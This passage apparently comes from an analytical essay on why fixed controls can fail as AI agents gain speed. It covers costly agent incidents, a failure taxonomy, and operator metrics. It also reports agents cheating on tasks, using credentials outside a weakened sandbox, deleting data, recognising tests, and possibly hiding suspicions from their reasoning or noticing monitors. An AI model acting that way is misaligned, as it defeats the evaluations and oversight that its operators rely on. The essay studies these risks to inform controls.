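Speed mattered much more in a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. A financial services company had an agent that corrected anomalies in its accounts. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the agent met a corrupted entry and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to repair the entry, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and also disrupted live transactions.

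The agent made at least 250 requests a minute at about $3.33 each, or $830 a minute. Somebody noticed it within the hour, which would have been quick enough for a clerk who retried the same repair once a minute and spent $200 in an hour. An automatic halt after five minutes would have limited the agent's bill to roughly $4,200, and a $1,000 spending cap would have stopped it in just over a minute.

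Of these cases, this one best supports the view that higher speed can make a control inadequate. Noticing a mistake within an hour is a reasonable standard for human work, but it failed here because the agent was 250 times as fast as the imagined clerk. However, there was no spending cap for the agent's speed to make inadequate, and Mandiant's case includes no record of how the company's checks performed with a slower agent.

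A slow agent can cost more than a fast one if nobody checks its spending. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project over nearly five months before anyone noticed. That averages about $8 a minute, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, but the total was 36 times as large.

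| Incident | Time to harm | Time to detection | Control in place | Would a faster stop have helped? | Would a tighter control have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Seconds, by the agent's account | Unpublished | Written instructions | Hardly | Yes, a separate live database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | At most 10 minutes | Written instructions and an access token | Hardly | Yes, a 48-hour delay or a narrower token |
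| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Built up over less than an hour | Under an hour | Someone noticing | Yes | Yes, a spending cap |
| Amazon, reported August 2026 | Built up over nearly 5 months | Nearly 5 months | Cost oversight that missed it | Yes | Yes, a budget that halts the project |

A tighter control would have helped in all four cases, and a faster stop would have helped in those where the harm built up gradually. None of the cases shows the same control at two levels of leverage, so they are stronger evidence that firms leave out basic controls than that good controls have become inadequate for agents.

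### What collections of failures can show

Larger collections of failures might reveal patterns that single cases can't. Telukunta and colleagues gathered 62 publicly documented failures of AI agents and sorted them by four layers of governance: control of a single agent, interaction between agents, human supervision, and the operation of a whole fleet. Fifty-one of the failures (82%) involved more than one layer.

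The layers are Telukunta and colleagues' own categories, and a failure can belong to a layer where the firm had no defence, so the finding doesn't mean that 51 agents broke through several defences in a row. The PocketOS case would probably count under several layers, although an access token was the only barrier between the agent and the data.

Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure mainly to the earliest layer that, working properly, could have interrupted it. For 52 of the 62 failures (84%), that layer was control of a single agent, for example through narrower permissions or an automatic halt. They had expected a larger share to belong mainly to interaction or supervision, and they acknowledge that their rule favours the first layer. Still, if they are right about what could have interrupted these failures, most of the firms lacked a working version of a fairly simple control.

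The coding is also uncertain. AI models coded the cases, and the first author settled their disagreements. When one model coded the cases twice from differently worded instructions, the agreement score was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With a model from another company, the score fell to 0.64, and settling the new disagreements added 13 cases the first round had left out. These scores cover all 363 screened cases, most of which never entered the final set, so they are weak evidence about the reliability of the 82%.

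The study's main weakness as evidence on fixed controls is that it doesn't relate failures to the agents' speed, reach or volume of action. The most common failures it reports include attacks through hostile instructions, which can succeed against a slow agent as well as a fast one.

The dates of the failures don't settle the question either. The collection has 14 failures from 2023 and 2024 together, 37 from 2025, and 11 from January to July 2026. Telukunta and colleagues describe the record as accelerating, but 11 in seven months is about 19 a year, about half the 2025 total. The drop may only reflect the time reports take to reach public databases. And without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these counts.

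Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. However, Cyera sells data security, and a list of failures leaves out the agents whose controls worked. Some of the most striking claims about how fast agents cause damage are also poorly supported. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

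### Faster attacks and ordinary defences

Cyberattacks are a test of whether speed alone defeats fixed defences, because attackers have begun to use agents on a large scale. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said such attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

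In the March edition of its report, Mandiant found that the most pressing problems were rarely new kinds of attack specific to AI. But in its post introducing that edition, Google Cloud argues that defenders need to move away from static controls because attackers' software now adapts. Google Cloud sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

The agency's finding makes sense because some controls remove a possibility, while others only catch a share of bad events. Once a firm has repaired a software flaw, attackers can't use it no matter how many times they try. A filter that catches 99% of malicious emails lets more of them through as attacks multiply. A token that could only manage web domains would have removed a possibility too, protecting PocketOS's data from an agent of any speed.

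Whether some good practices are adequate depends on how fast attackers can act. Suppose attackers used to need a week to exploit a newly published flaw, and a firm repairs such flaws within five days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the same schedule leaves the firm exposed for up to four days. The five-day schedule is then a fixed control that has become inadequate, even though prompt repair remains good practice.

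The agency's account is also about outsiders trying to get in. A firm's own agent starts inside with valid credentials, so defences against intruders may not restrain it.

### Fault rates that change with the model

A control can also become inadequate, or adequate again, when the firm changes the model behind its agent. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan (2026) measured how often agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

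| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. A firm that switched from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from the same supplier, could have nearly eight times as much cheating for its checks to catch if its own work resembled the test. That is a large assumption, because a test for cheating has to offer an opportunity to cheat, and ordinary work may seldom offer one.

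Fault rates can also fall steeply. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic weakened the sandbox around its models. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The exposure formula treats the share of harmful actions like any other factor. If the fault rate in real work fell as much as it did in Anthropic's test, an agent could take about twelve times as many actions and produce the same number of faults. A firm that tracks only leverage would tighten its checks unnecessarily in that case, and would miss the danger when a cheaper model made more faults at the same volume.

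A monitor's miss rate could rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes, because once the obvious mistakes are gone, the few that remain may be harder to catch.

### Models that recognise tests

A low fault rate in a test is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

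A test before release is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it will at work. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and has a fault rate q in the rest. The tester then measures

measured fault rate = (1 − r) × q

If a model misbehaves only in tests it doesn't recognise, its overall test result understates how often it misbehaves in those tests. With a measured rate of 1%, a model that recognises half of its tests misbehaves in 2% of the rest. If it recognises 96%, it misbehaves in 25% of the rest. Its behaviour at work would be far worse than its test result if nothing there made it suspect a test.

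Running more tests of the same kind helps less if the model can recognise them as tests. After 3,000 runs without a fault, a tester could normally be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 96% of the runs as tests, only 120 would provide information about its unobserved behaviour, and the tester could be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below 2.5%.

This is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may still act as it would have otherwise. It might also suspect a test during real work and behave well because of that. Test recognition is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox test, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 and presumably voiced less suspicion.

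A set of tests is itself a fixed control. If each new model recognises more of the tests as tests, the results become less informative even though the questions haven't changed. Developers can make tests more realistic, but if a model learns to leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning, the tests could seem more realistic than they are. Monitoring models in deployment avoids part of this problem because the work is real, but a model may still notice the monitor.

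### Indicators an operator can track

Before an incident occurs, an operator can use five measurements to check whether a control is still adequate, though each can raise false alarms.

| Indicator | Reason to track it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before stop, divided by tolerable loss | Growth in leverage uses up the safety margin | A busy season in which the tolerable loss rises too |
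| Review backlog | Requests are arriving faster than people can review them | A short rush, or a reviewer on holiday |
| Seconds per approval | Reviewers may have stopped reading | Practice, simpler requests or a clearer screen |
| Failures caused per failure | Errors are spreading between agents | One outside fault that affects many agents at once |
| Fault rate after each model change | The check was tuned to a different model | Chance, or a grader that rejects correct answers in new wording |

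For the first indicator, the shop needs to measure its stopping time rather than take it from its emergency plan. It can set up a test account that receives duplicate refunds and time how long staff take to notice and stop the agent. With a tolerable loss of $5,000, the ratio is 0.3 for one copy of the agent and 6 for twenty. An alarm at 1 would come too late, because an agent fleet whose actions grow tenfold a year goes from 0.5 to 1 in under four months. The shop should also raise the tolerable loss only when it can afford to lose more, because otherwise the ratio will fall without any reduction in the possible loss.

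The age of the oldest waiting request measures backlog better than the number of requests, because reviewers may clear easy cases first and leave difficult ones for days. A backlog from a rush after a sale should clear within a day or two, but one that keeps growing from one Friday to the next points to a lasting shortage of reviewers. Agents send no further requests while they wait for an answer, which limits the backlog, so the shop should also record how long they are idle.

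A short queue can mean that reviewers are rushing, so the backlog is best read alongside the time spent on each approval. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word refund request takes 36 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it in four seconds has either skipped most of it or found a reliable shortcut. Approval fatigue and growing skill both make approvals quicker, and the shop can tell them apart by planting a few bad requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses.

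To estimate the cascade factor, the shop has to trace each failure to its cause. If 40 of 100 failures started independently and the other 60 followed from earlier ones, each failure caused an average of 0.6 others, which gives a factor of 0.6. But if the payment company has an outage, all twenty copies may fail in the same minute. If the shop wrongly treats the first failure as the cause of the other nineteen, it gets a factor of 0.95 and may split up its fleet unnecessarily. The logs therefore need to record which notes and messages each agent relied on.

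After a model change, the shop can run the new version on 1,000 old complaints with known answers. If the old version's error rate was 1%, an equally good new version would make ten errors on average. An alarm set at 17 or more errors would go off by chance after about one in 37 changes that left the error rate the same, and would catch about 78% of changes that doubled it. A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful changes but raise more false alarms. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 refunds, the same precision requires 10,000 complaints.
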